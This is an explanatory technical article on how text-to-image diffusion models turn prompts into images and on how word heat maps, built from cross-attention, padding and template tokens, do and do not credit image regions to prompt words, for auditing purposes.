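# Explaining text-to-image diffusion models: crediting image regions to prompt words and auditing outputs

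## How a prompt becomes an image, and what it means to credit a word

A text-to-image diffusion model is a machine-learning system that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt at each step. The model learns the link between the word "red" and red pixels from captioned images, not from rules written by developers, and stores it across a very large number of parameters. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters that learned from five billion captioned images.

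After a model generates an image, researchers try to link parts of it back to words in the prompt. An attribution is a score or map that credits part of an output to part of the input. For images, it is usually a heat map laid over the picture, brighter where a word gets more credit. Auditors who look for bias or copied material are also interested in these maps, because they seem to show why a picture came out as it did. Whether they do depends on how the model processes the prompt.

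### From words to pixels

A tokenizer first splits a prompt such as "a red umbrella on a beach" into tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a special marker. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version from 2022, the sequence always has 77 tokens. This prompt's six words take up six of them, and the other 71 are special tokens (a start marker, an end marker and padding). The text encoder, a separate language network, then turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers that also depends on other words in the prompt. After encoding, even the special tokens can hold much of the prompt's meaning.

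*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, which also works on a compressed form of the image. An autoencoder learns to shrink an image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and to rebuild the image from it. The diffusion model removes noise from the latent rather than from the pixels. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a latent of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, one forty-eighth as many numbers as the pixels need.

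The denoiser, the network that removes the noise, is trained on real images. It receives an image's latent with a known amount of random noise mixed in, along with the caption's text vectors and the step number, and learns to predict the noise. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the true noise. Generation uses the same network but starts from random noise alone, set by a number called the seed. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise and a sampling rule subtracts part of the predicted noise. Tang and colleagues used 30 steps. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), a recent open model, takes 50 steps in its base version and 16 in a faster one. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

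A good part of the picture comes from the seed. The prompt doesn't specify whether the umbrella stands on the left or the right, or how much sky there is. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), who worked with Google's Imagen model, note in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* that the same prompt gives drastically different pictures with two different seeds. A method that divides the whole image among the words will therefore credit them with some features that came from the seed.

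### Cross-attention

In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, and in their larger successor SDXL, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its grid of image features layer by layer and then enlarges it again. The prompt enters at several of those resolutions through cross-attention, the operation by which each image patch takes a weighted mix of text vectors that do not themselves change. Rombach and colleagues write it as

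Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, the matrix of queries, has one row for each image patch. K (the keys) and V (the values) have one row for each token. The model gets Q by multiplying the current image features by a learned matrix, and gets K and V by multiplying the text vectors by two other learned matrices. The product QKᵀ is a table of match scores, with a row for each patch and a column for each token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query or key vector, keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V gives each patch its own mix of the value vectors.

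In an invented example, a patch in the umbrella's canopy puts a weight of 0.3 on "umbrella", 0.2 on "red" and 0.05 on "beach", with the remaining 0.45 spread over the other tokens, including the markers. The column of weights for "umbrella" across all patches is a small heat map, and most word maps start from such columns. But a weight doesn't reflect how large the token's value vector is or what later layers do with the result. Each patch's weights must add up to 1, even if the prompt is irrelevant to that patch. The U-Net also contains self-attention layers, in which patches exchange information, so redness that enters at one patch can reach another without showing up in the second patch's cross-attention weights. Each layer has several parallel "heads", and each head has its own table of weights at every denoising step, so making one map per word requires choosing how to combine the tables.

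The weights do have a causal role, at least for layout. Hertz and colleagues generated a lemon cake, then changed the prompt to other kinds of cake while keeping the seed, and the new pictures had a completely different structure. When they copied the attention tables from the first run into the second, the composition stayed. The copying could even override the text. In one case they changed a prompt from a bicycle to a car, used the old tables at every step, and still got a bicycle. This is good evidence that the tables help determine where things go and what shape they have, but much weaker evidence that one column, averaged over a whole run, measures its word's full effect on the image.

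### Guidance

Most diffusion models run the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network for both jobs by randomly replacing the condition with a null token during training. When generating, they combine the two noise predictions:

ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z)

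Here z is the noisy latent, c is the condition (in this case the prompt), ε(z, c) is the noise predicted with the prompt, ε(z) is the noise predicted without it, and w is the guidance strength. The formula can be rearranged as ε(z, c) + w [ε(z, c) − ε(z)], which shows that guidance amplifies the prompt's effect on the prediction. If the predicted noise for one number in the latent is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without, guidance with w = 6.5 gives 1.8. Many tools call 1 + w the "guidance scale", so Stable Diffusion's familiar setting of 7.5 means w = 6.5. In Ho and Salimans' experiments, which used image classes instead of written prompts, guidance improved quality but reduced variety.

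The bracketed difference is interesting for attribution because it directly measures the prompt's effect on one step. However, it covers the prompt as a whole and does not separate the contributions of individual words. Attention weights from the prompted run include neither the multiplication by w nor the unprompted prediction.

### Diffusion transformers and joint attention

Newer models replace the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, presented the design of Stable Diffusion 3 and argued that feeding the denoiser a fixed text representation "is not ideal". Their model cuts the latent into patches of two by two cells, puts the patch vectors and the text vectors in one long sequence, and lets every element attend to every other. This is joint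 attention, in which text and image vectors update each other. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, write it for Stable Diffusion 3 and for FLUX, the model family of Black Forest Labs, as

(oₓ, oₚ) = softmax(qₓₚ kₓₚᵀ) vₓₚ

The subscript x stands for image patches and p for prompt tokens, and the double subscript means the two sequences joined end to end. The outputs oₓ and oₚ feed the next layer's image and text vectors. *Seg4Diff* (2025) divides the table of weights into four blocks: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text. Only the image-to-text block resembles the old cross-attention table, and its rows no longer add up to 1 because part of each patch's weight goes to other patches.

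The larger change is that each layer of a diffusion transformer updates the text vectors with information from the image, whereas a U-Net gives every layer the same text vectors. Halfway through a diffusion transformer, the column labelled "umbrella" therefore refers to a vector that already contains some information from the image, which makes a heat map drawn from that column harder to interpret as credit to the word the user typed.

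A prompt can also affect the image without going through attention to individual words. Stable Diffusion 3 condenses the prompt into a single pooled vector and uses it, together with the step number, to adjust the features in every layer. Esser and colleagues say the pooled vector keeps only coarse information, so the model also needs the full sequence of token vectors. *FullFlow* (2026) describes the same arrangement in FLUX.1 [dev], the 2024 open version of FLUX, with token vectors from one encoder (T5) and a pooled vector from another (CLIP). If "red" tints the whole scene through the pooled vector, the attention weights will not show how.

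### Open and closed generators in 2026

An outsider can read attention weights or alter a value inside the network only if the model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its learned parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rates models with the Elo system used in chess. In its ranking with entries up to September 2026, the top 17 models are all closed. The best open model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, is 18th with a rating of 1035, against 1195 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the OpenAI picture about seven times in ten. The next open models are Ideogram 4.0 and FLUX.2 [dev].

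FLUX 3 Image Klein came out in October 2026, after those entries. In the company's own evaluation, it beat Qwen-Image-2.1 and two closed models, Ideogram V4.5 and FLUX.2 [pro], but the comparison left out OpenAI's and Google's generators. Its weights and inference code are public, so an auditor can inspect its layers.

Several leading closed models may not be diffusion models. In an addendum to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI (2025) described that model's image generation as autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text, and contrasted it with the company's earlier diffusion model, DALL·E. OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0, released in April 2026, used diffusion, autoregression or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers training data,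 safety filters and watermarks but not the architecture. Google DeepMind's model card for Nano Banana 2, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), describes the architecture only as "based on Gemini 3 Flash". Open-weight models are not always pure diffusion models either. GLM-Image, from the Chinese company Z.ai, joins an autoregressive model to a diffusion decoder, as *Refining Words in Pictures* explains, so a word may have had much of its effect on the image before any denoising begins.

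| Model | Rank | Elo | Weights | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1 | 1195 | closed | undisclosed |
| Nano Banana 2 | 6 | 1124 | closed | "based on Gemini 3 Flash" |
| GLM-Image | 104 | 889 | open | autoregressive model plus diffusion decoder |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 105 | 888 | open | diffusion transformer, joint attention |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 129 | 841 | open | diffusion transformer, joint attention |
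| Stable Diffusion XL | 161 | 677 | open | U-Net, cross-attention |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 162 | 548 | open | U-Net, cross-attention |

The models on which researchers developed and tested word maps sit near the bottom of the ranking's 165 entries. Researchers would have to test whether results from Stable Diffusion 2 carry over to a 2026 model. With a closed model, an outside auditor can change the prompt and compare the pictures, but has to compare whole sets of pictures if the service does not let users fix the seed. The developer's own staff can examine the model's internals, but an autoregressive generator has no denoising prediction to analyse.

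### Four questions behind one map

Suppose a tool maps the word "umbrella" onto the finished beach picture and highlights the canopy. A viewer can read that map as the answer to any of four different questions.

Software can locate an umbrella in a finished picture without access to the generator that made it. Tang and colleagues compared their cross-attention maps with hand-drawn object outlines and measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area, averaged over cases. On 80 common object classes, their maps scored at most 64.8 out of 100, while Mask2Former, a segmentation model that works from pixels alone, scored 84.0. A map can therefore outline objects accurately and still contain no information about how the picture was generated.

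Attention weights show, by definition, which word the model attended to for a given patch, head, layer and step. By contrast, the concept maps of Helbling and colleagues can locate the sky in an image whose prompt doesn't contain the word "sky", using extra vectors that have no effect on the image. These maps therefore don't credit any part of the prompt for the sky.

Finding out what would change without a word requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to a word, vector or internal value, made to see how the image changes. The lemon cakes suggest that the change can extend far beyond the bright patch on a word's map. Tang and colleagues decided against building their maps from small changes to the input, partly because even minor ones produced significantly different images in their pilot runs. They also found entanglement, the spread of a word's effect to objects or background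 it was not meant to describe. With the layout held fixed, a different adjective changed the entire image, so deleting "red" might alter the sky. Conversely, if a model has mostly seen such umbrellas on sand, deleting "beach" may leave the sand in place, however much attention the word received.

Training-data attribution estimates which training images a picture came from. It needs other methods, because no attention weight corresponds to a training image.

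Tang and colleagues asked how a word influences parts of an image, which is a question about cause. They tested how well their maps overlapped with object outlines and how well people thought the highlighting fitted the word, and they rightly concluded that the maps were "plausible". An attribution is plausible when it looks right to people or matches object outlines, and faithful when it reflects what the model's computation depended on. A map for "red" that covers only the canopy is plausible, but it is unfaithful as an account of the word's whole effect if deleting the word also changes the sky. A map that highlighted the entire image might be faithful even though it would look wrong to most people.

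The difference matters more once somebody keeps the maps as records. An explainability layer is software around or inside an image generator that produces and stores attributions with each output. It can save attention weights and internal values during generation if it runs inside the generator, but it can save only prompts, images and the results of further runs if it is wrapped around a closed model. In both cases, anyone checking the record later needs the exact model version, prompt, seed, sampling rule, number of steps and guidance strength to repeat the generation.

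Research software already keeps part of such a record. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit for diffusion models that logs each run's model identifier, random seeds and full specification of any intervention. They distinguish token grounding, which finds where a prompt token appears in the image, from causal patching, which swaps internal values to see what each component does. If an explainability layer stored only grounding maps, a later reader could not tell whether any of them was faithful.

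## Where a word's meaning sits after the text is encoded

A text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the final vector at a word's position isn't guaranteed to represent that word. In "a red umbrella on a beach", the vector for "umbrella" may also contain redness, or may contain very little about the umbrella. Most word maps still treat the vector as if it represented the word. Because the denoiser receives only these final vectors, a map labelled "umbrella" shows the image regions associated with whatever the vector at that position contains.

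The encoder determines how much information can mix between tokens. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 use versions of CLIP, which pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "red umbrella", the vector for "red" therefore cannot contain anything about "umbrella". The start token's vector is the same for every prompt, while the end token's vector can draw on all the words. CLIP learns by matching captions with images. Kim and No (2026) point out in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that this training optimises only the end token's vector to represent the caption, so the other vectors are not directly trained to represent their own words. T5, the main encoder of FLUX.1, passes information in both directions.

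### Which tokens hold an item

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, tested which tokens hold a given meaning. Their unit is the lexical item, a word or fixed expression that names one thing, such as "pelican" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Their procedure has five steps:

1. Encode the full prompt, which gives the vectors h₁ to h_N.
2. Encode a sequence of the same length that contains only padding, which gives the "clean" vectors p₁ to p_N.
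3. Choose a set of tokens S. Keep hᵢ at the positions in S and put pᵢ at all the others.
4. Generate an image from the mixed sequence.
5. Ask a vision-language model whether the item appears in the image.

T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an". Of their three vectors, only the one for "lic" produces a pelican by itself. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the vector for "Gate" alone is enough to represent the whole expression.

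The main experiments used FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast version of FLUX.1, with 1,053 prompts and five seeds per prompt. The prompts contained 3,891 different nouns, names and adjectives. In 89% of cases, at least one token was enough to depict its item. Among items with two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens could not depict the item alone. Kaplan and colleagues then replaced all of these weaker tokens in 339 prompts. Of the images that had matched their prompts before, 98.9% still did, and the overall share of matching images rose from 83.5% to 87.0%. The weaker tokens were therefore mostly dispensable by the time they reached the denoiser. They may still have been necessary earlier, because "pe" and "an" help the encoder recognise a pelican, and the experiment did not test removing those letters from the prompt.

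Items for which no single token was enough were usually missing from the picture even when all their tokens were present (88% of cases). Kaplan and colleagues decoded the vectors of these neglected items back into text and got an accurate description 67% of the time. For "tuba", the decoded text described a musical instrument with a mouthpiece, although the denoiser had failed to draw a tuba. An object can therefore be missing either because the encoder represents it poorly or because the denoiser cannot draw it from a good representation, and a blank heat map does not show which of these happened.

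Results with CLIP were quite different. In SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, 55% of items had no token that could depict them. The end token alone gave an image that matched the whole prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the unaltered prompt. The words did poorly partly because isolating a word's vector also replaces the end token's vector, where CLIP concentrates much of the information.

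### Leakage between words

The same procedure can detect whether a word's vector contains information from elsewhere in the prompt. Kaplan and colleagues generated one image from an item's vectors as encoded in the full prompt and another from the item encoded by itself. If another item from the prompt appeared only in the first image, they counted this as information flowing between the two items.

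In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produced a billiard table. With "chair" in place of "table", it produced a swimming pool. A heat map labelled "pool" could outline the billiard table accurately without showing that "table" had changed the vector before denoising began. The map would show where the vector at that position acted, not the effect of the word "pool" itself.

Most words did not influence each other in this way. In "a green dog", for example, the vector for "dog" contained no visible green. Of 15,950 pairs of items, 10.65% showed a flow of information, about equally often forwards and backwards through the prompt. Some of this flow was harmless, as between "old" and "man" in "a portrait of an old man". After excluding pairs that belong together, Kaplan and colleagues put unintended leakage at 6.5%. In Sana, a model whose encoder passes information only forwards, 17.45%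 of pairs showed a flow. These rates are rough because the vision-language model agreed with human judges on only 81% of the cross-item cases they checked, which is a large error for an effect that occurs in about one pair in ten.

An attempt to repair misreadings gives stronger evidence that the encoder causes some of them. The prompt "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station" produced a zebra crossing. When Kaplan and colleagues encoded "standing zebra" by itself and put the resulting vectors into the encoded prompt, the model produced the animal. On 110 prompts with ambiguous words, this repair reduced misreadings from 94% to 14% in FLUX.1 [schnell] and from 79% to 20% in FLUX.1 [dev]. The starting rates are a poor guide to how often misreadings occur in ordinary use, because the researchers had selected prompts that went wrong.

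Kaplan and colleagues also tried the 110 prompts on Nano Banana, a closed Google model, changing the context, for example from "baseball stadium" to "football stadium". The original context distorted the ambiguous word in 26% of prompts, and in 42% of those where the context came first. They take this as evidence of leakage in the encoder, but finished images alone cannot show where in a closed model the distortion arises.

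### Start and end tokens in Stable Diffusion 1.5

*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) averaged the cross-attention weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 over 2,600 prompts. The start token received more than 0.9 of the weight, and the other 76 tokens shared the rest. Yet the start token has no prompt content. When Yi and colleagues filled all 77 positions with its vector, the images were unrelated to the prompt.

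They conclude that the start token mainly adjusts the weights on the other tokens. Since each patch's weights add up to 1, weight on this token leaves less for the words. In *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) masked one vector at a time and found that only masking the start token changed an image's overall content. A high weight on this token therefore reflects a real role in generation, but does not show which word shaped the patch.

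To compare the words with the end tokens, Yi and colleagues took 3,000 pairs of prompts and exchanged the end-token vectors within each pair. The words of "a blue bird", for example, went into the denoiser with the end tokens of "a brown chair". Stable Diffusion 1.5 fills unused positions with copies of the end token, so the exchange covered the padding as well. Three automatic measures then compared each image with both prompts:

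| Measure | Match with the words' prompt | Match with the end tokens' prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (similarity of image and text features) | 0.236 | 0.276 |
| BLIP-VQA (yes-or-no questions about the image) | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| MiniGPT4-CoT (rating after a written description) | 0.647 | 0.721 |

The images were closer to the prompt that supplied the end tokens on every measure, but the margins were modest. Unaltered prompts scored 0.900 on BLIP-VQA, so the mixed images matched neither prompt well. Colours and textures from the other prompt's words sometimes still appeared, probably because a colour can fit whatever shape the end tokens produce.

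The end tokens also had the advantage of outnumbering the word tokens, since a three-word prompt leaves 73 positions for end tokens. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words to fill more of the sequence, the images moved back towards the prompt the words came from.

Two more results from these experiments matter for heat maps. When Yi and colleagues swapped only the end tokens' keys, which help set the attention weights, the images still matched the prompt that supplied the words (CLIPScore 0.313, against 0.188 for the other prompt). When they swapped only the values, the images matched the other prompt slightly better (0.263 against 0.254). Most of the end tokens' influence therefore passes through the values, which attention weights do not measure. The words' heat maps were also misleading in the examples they inspected. The map for a noun such as "chair" followed the outline of the object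 that appeared, even when that object came from the other prompt and was not a chair.

### When the text acts

Yi and colleagues also measured how long the text needs to be present during denoising. They generated 30,000 images using only the unprompted prediction for the last part of the process. The table gives results for 50 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in PixArt-Alpha, a diffusion transformer that uses cross-attention. The text score is CLIPScore multiplied by 100.

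| Final steps without text | Text score, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Time saved, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Text score, PixArt-Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.04 | 0% | 28.16 |
| 10 | 31.00 | 7.84% | 27.98 |
| 20 | 30.89 | 18.10% | 25.72 |
| 30 | 30.49 | 27.18% | 19.64 |
| 40 | 28.17 | 35.24% | 14.99 |
| 50 | 16.68 | 48.47% | 14.59 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, using text in only the first 20 steps brought the score within 2% of the full run. (Yi and colleagues write that removing text from 20 steps gives a saving of more than 27%, but their table lists 18.10% for 20 steps and 27.18% for 30.) Their explanation is that early steps settle the overall shapes, and later steps add detail that depends mostly on the image so far.

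PixArt-Alpha's score fell much more when the text was removed after 20 steps. With a different sampler and 25 steps in total, it kept most of its score with text in only the first ten. The cut-off thus depends on both model and sampler. At least in Stable Diffusion 1.5, steps where the text no longer makes much difference can dominate a map that averages attention evenly over all steps.

### Padding in six models

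Yi and colleagues moved the end token and the padding together. Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, examined padding by itself in six models, with 500 prompts and ten seeds for each. They first kept either the prompt's vectors or the padding's vectors after encoding and replaced the rest with clean padding, as Kaplan and colleagues later did for single items. They compared the results with images from the full encoded prompt using KID, a distance between two sets of images that is lower when the sets are more alike. They reported it for five of the models:

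| Model | Text encoder | KID, prompt vectors only | KID, padding vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | trained with the denoiser | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | adapted for image generation | 7.37 | 0.48 |

In the models with frozen encoders, whose parameters stay fixed while the denoiser learns, the padding held almost no useful information after encoding. In LDM and LLaMA-UNet, the encoder had learned during training to put meaning in the padding. LLaMA-UNet's padding even produced images closer to the originals than its word vectors did. Most of that information was in the padding nearest the words.

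Padding that is empty after encoding can still gain information during denoising if the model uses joint attention. To test this, Toker and colleagues ran the full prompt and a padding-only prompt side by side and replaced vectors before every attention block at every step. In FLUX.1, images from the padding alone had a CLIPScore of 0.22 with the prompt, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for clean padding. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding produced a cosy style but not the requested scene. Toker and colleagues interpret such padding as working memory, where the denoiser stores visual information for later use. Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL use cross-attention, which never updates the text vectors, so their padding cannot serve this purpose.

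Of the six models, Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL ignored padding, LDM and LLaMA-UNet filled it with information during encoding, and FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 used it during denoising.

### Why the findings on padding seem to conflict

End tokens and padding outweigh the words in Stable Diffusion 1.5, yet Stable Diffusion 2 can ignore padding. These findings differ partly because Toker and colleagues treated the real end token separately from padding. In Stable Diffusion 2, that token alone gave a CLIPScore of 0.31, against 0.33 for the full prompt. Both groups therefore found that a special token can hold most of a prompt's meaning.

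The models also pad prompts differently: Stable Diffusion 1.4 repeats the end token, while version 2.1 uses an exclamation mark. Kim and No found that the padding vectors in 1.4 are nearly identical to the end token's vector, whereas those in 2.1 form a separate cluster. They present their findings as contradicting those of Toker and colleagues, but the two groups tested different models. Kim and No do refute the general rule that padding is irrelevant whenever the encoder is frozen, since the encoder in 1.4 is frozen too.

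In their experiments, swapping only the end vector between two prompts had no visible effect, but swapping it together with the padding changed the image to fit the other prompt. Kim and No then set vectors to zero for 458 prompts that make the model reproduce a training image, and measured how similar each new image was to the unaltered output. The similarity score was 0.95 with the end vector set to zero, 0.42 with the word vectors set to zero and 0.07 with the padding set to zero. Memorised prompts may exaggerate the role of padding, so these figures should not be applied to ordinary prompts.

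Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *STEDiff* that a single end token can give an image similar to the one from the full prompt, which fits the same account. A copy of the end token that is sufficient on its own can still be unnecessary when dozens of others remain. However, later copies drift away from the first, especially in complex prompts.

Yu and colleagues seem to report the opposite, that word vectors matter more than padding, but they compared equal numbers of each. In a six-word prompt, masking six padding vectors leaves 63 others and the end token in place, so a small effect is unsurprising. Their finding concerns the importance of a single vector, while Yi and colleagues measured the combined effect of a large group. Another result from Yu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the end-token swap. They turned a dog into a cat by replacing only the word's vector and keeping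 the padding from the dog prompt. This result rests on selected images rather than scores over thousands of pairs, but it suggests that the end tokens do not always determine the object.

The result also depends on what replaces the end-token vectors. When Yi and colleagues replaced all of them with zeros, CLIPScore fell from 0.311 to 0.241. Kim and No instead padded with exclamation marks and zeroed only the single end vector, and the score on 1,500 ordinary prompts barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.34. In a causal encoder, the vectors for exclamation marks after the words can carry information from the prompt. Zeros carry none, and they may also be unlike any input in the denoiser's training. A large change after zeroing could therefore come from either the lost information or the unfamiliar input.

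### Template tokens in newer models

Several recent generators use a language model as their text encoder and wrap the prompt in a chat template, a fixed set of instructions and markers. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the attention from image patches to text goes to the template tokens. On 553 short prompts, the share was 76% in Qwen-Image, 92% in FLUX.2 and 67% in Krea-2-Turbo. On prompts about ten times as long, it fell to 29% in Qwen-Image, although each template token still received about seven times as much attention as a prompt token.

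Right after encoding, the template tokens contain little of the prompt. When Li and colleagues swapped them between prompts, the images still showed what the words described. Inside the denoiser, the same tokens help maintain the object. In a test with "An apple", preventing them from attending to the prompt words left the apple largely intact, but preventing them from attending to the image patches erased it within the first two blocks. Li and colleagues infer that the words act on the patches in the first block, the template tokens collect the object's identity from the patches in the second, and later layers draw on the template tokens.

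This is a more detailed version of the working memory that Toker and colleagues found in FLUX.1. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) suspect something similar in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, based on text tokens with unusually large vectors. The causal evidence is still narrow, because Li and colleagues tested a sped-up model with a single denoising step and showed a limited number of prompt pairs. Replacing the template tokens' internal values with those from a banana prompt did not produce a banana, so the image patches must hold part of the object's identity.

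Their pruning experiment is more worrying for anyone who builds maps from word columns. In the last 80% of the denoising steps, they switched off the quarter of attention heads that attended most to the prompt's words. Accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects and attributes, fell only from 76.1% to 74.7%, though a measure of visual quality dropped further. The heads with the strongest word maps were therefore largely unnecessary for getting the objects right in those steps.

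### What a map should group and show

A word's map should combine the maps of all its tokens, so that "pe", "lic" and "an" form one map for "pelican". The user should still be able to see how the tokens were grouped, because the combined map can't show which of them the denoiser needed.

The display should also include special tokens. If software drops them and rescales the rest, a viewer cannot tell that the start token took more than nine-tenths of the weight in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For that model, it makes sense to report the start token's share separately and group the end token with its padding copies. In Stable Diffusion 2, the end token should be separate from the padding, and in Qwen-Image or FLUX.2, the template tokens need their own group. A sharp outline is not enough to justify a word label on any of these maps, because in *Seg4Diff*, individual padding tokens attended to distinct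 image regions even though the prompt was empty.

For an ambiguous word, the display could add two small images, one generated from the item's vectors as encoded in the prompt and one from the item encoded alone. A user would then see that "pool" had become a billiard table. This requires two extra generations per item and access to the encoder's output. With CLIP, it would often fail because few single words can produce the object they name.

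Attribution maps should show early and late denoising steps separately, with the boundary chosen by testing the model and sampler in use. In a model with joint attention, they should also show layers separately, because the text vectors change from one layer to the next.

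## Word heat maps from cross-attention

Most word heat maps sum or average a token's columns of cross-attention weights over heads, layers and steps. Collecting these columns takes very little compute, and an early image-editing experiment gave researchers good reason to take them seriously.

### Copying weights from one prompt to another

Hertz and colleagues averaged the columns in Google's Imagen and found that patches on a bear gave the most weight to the word "bear". The maps from early steps already showed the layout of the picture.

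Their editing method, Prompt-to-Prompt, tests whether the weights help to produce that layout. It runs the original prompt and an edited prompt side by side from the same starting noise. At each step, it copies weights from the original run into the edited run but keeps the edited prompt's own value vectors. What it copies depends on the edit:

- To replace a word, it copies the whole table up to a chosen step, then lets the new prompt compute its own weights. Stopping early gives the new object room to take its own shape.
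- To add words, it copies only the columns of tokens that both prompts share.
- To strengthen or weaken a word, it multiplies that word's column by a number between −2 and 2. This can make a ball more or less fluffy.

The lemon cakes, and the bicycle that did not turn into a car, came from copying whole tables. Copying a single column more directly tests what a word map is supposed to show. When Hertz and colleagues copied only the column for "butterfly", the butterfly kept its form while its surroundings changed. In that example, at least, the weights on one word were enough to fix the object's shape.

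The method worked less well in Stable Diffusion. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the cross-attention tables in every layer, and the edits failed. For example, a dog did not fully become a rabbit, and a black car did not turn coral. When they instead copied the self-attention tables in layers 4 to 14, the object changed and the shapes were preserved. Much of the layout in Stable Diffusion therefore depends on connections between patches, which a word map does not show.

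Liu and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict a colour or an animal from a word's map alone, with ten options each. For the animals they list, average accuracy ranged from 93% to 98%, which the animals' outlines could explain. A car's outline reveals little about its colour, yet the classifier could sometimes predict the colour from the map for "car", with an accuracy of 80% for orange cars and 16% for yellow ones. A noun's map can thus reflect the adjective before it, as one would expect with CLIP as the encoder.

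### The DAAM algorithm

Stable Diffusion 1 has 128 cross-attention heads, so a run of 50 steps produces 6,400 small maps for every token. Tang and colleagues combined such maps into one per word and named the method DAAM, short for diffusion attentive attribution maps. It works as follows:

1. Record the weight that each patch gives to word k, for every step t, layer l and head h.
2. Enlarge each of these maps to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the patches.
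3. Add up all the enlarged maps.
4. To get a yes-or-no mask, keep the pixels whose total is at least a fraction τ of the highest total in the map.

In symbols, with Ã for an enlarged map:

Dₖ(x, y) = Σₜ Σₗ Σₕ Ãₜₗₕₖ(x, y)

Mₖ(x, y) = 1 if Dₖ(x, y) ≥ τ · max Dₖ, and 0 otherwise

D is the heat map and M is the mask. The sum weights every map equally. A coarse map of 16 by 16 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of a 512 by 512 pixel image, counts as much as a finer one. Maps from the last step also count as much as maps from the first.

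Tang and colleagues chose attention partly because the alternatives take more computation. Gradient methods calculate how a small change in the input would alter the output, and for a diffusion model they would need a backward pass through the network for every pixel at every denoising step. The model already computes attention weights as it generates an image, though researchers in language processing have long disputed whether attention explains a model's output at all.

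### How a tiny weight becomes a bright spot

A heat map's colour scale usually comes from dividing each word's map by its own maximum. The invented example below has two patches, one on the umbrella's canopy and one in the sky.

| Token | Weight, patch 1 (canopy) | Weight, patch 2 (sky) | Brightness, patch 1 | Brightness, patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
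| "red" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "umbrella" | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| All others | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The maps for "red" and "umbrella" both reach full brightness, "red" in the sky with 2% of the weight and "umbrella" on the canopy with 6%. On the canopy, "umbrella" received six times as much weight as "red" but looks only twice as bright. With a threshold of τ = 0.4, the mask for "red" covers both patches, and a viewer would conclude that redness had spread across the whole picture. The start token received more than nine-tenths of the weight in both patches, similar to its share in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

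The values shown for "red" depend on how the weights are scaled. Dividing both words' maps by the largest word weight, 0.06, would show "red" at 0.17 on the canopy and 0.33 in the sky. Dropping the start token and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 would give 0.13 on the canopy and 0.40 in the sky. This second method exaggerates the difference between the patches because the start token has more of the weight in the sky, leaving less for the words. Whatever the scale, a display should print each map's highest raw weight beside it.

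Published maps have this problem too. In a figure by Tang and colleagues, the map for a comma looks substantial, but they note in the caption that they scaled each map separately and that the comma's real values were weak. The formula in *SeeDiff* (2025), a method for making object masks, goes further and divides the map from each layer and step by its own maximum before averaging. A step where the highest weight is 0.001 then counts as much as one where it is 0.06.

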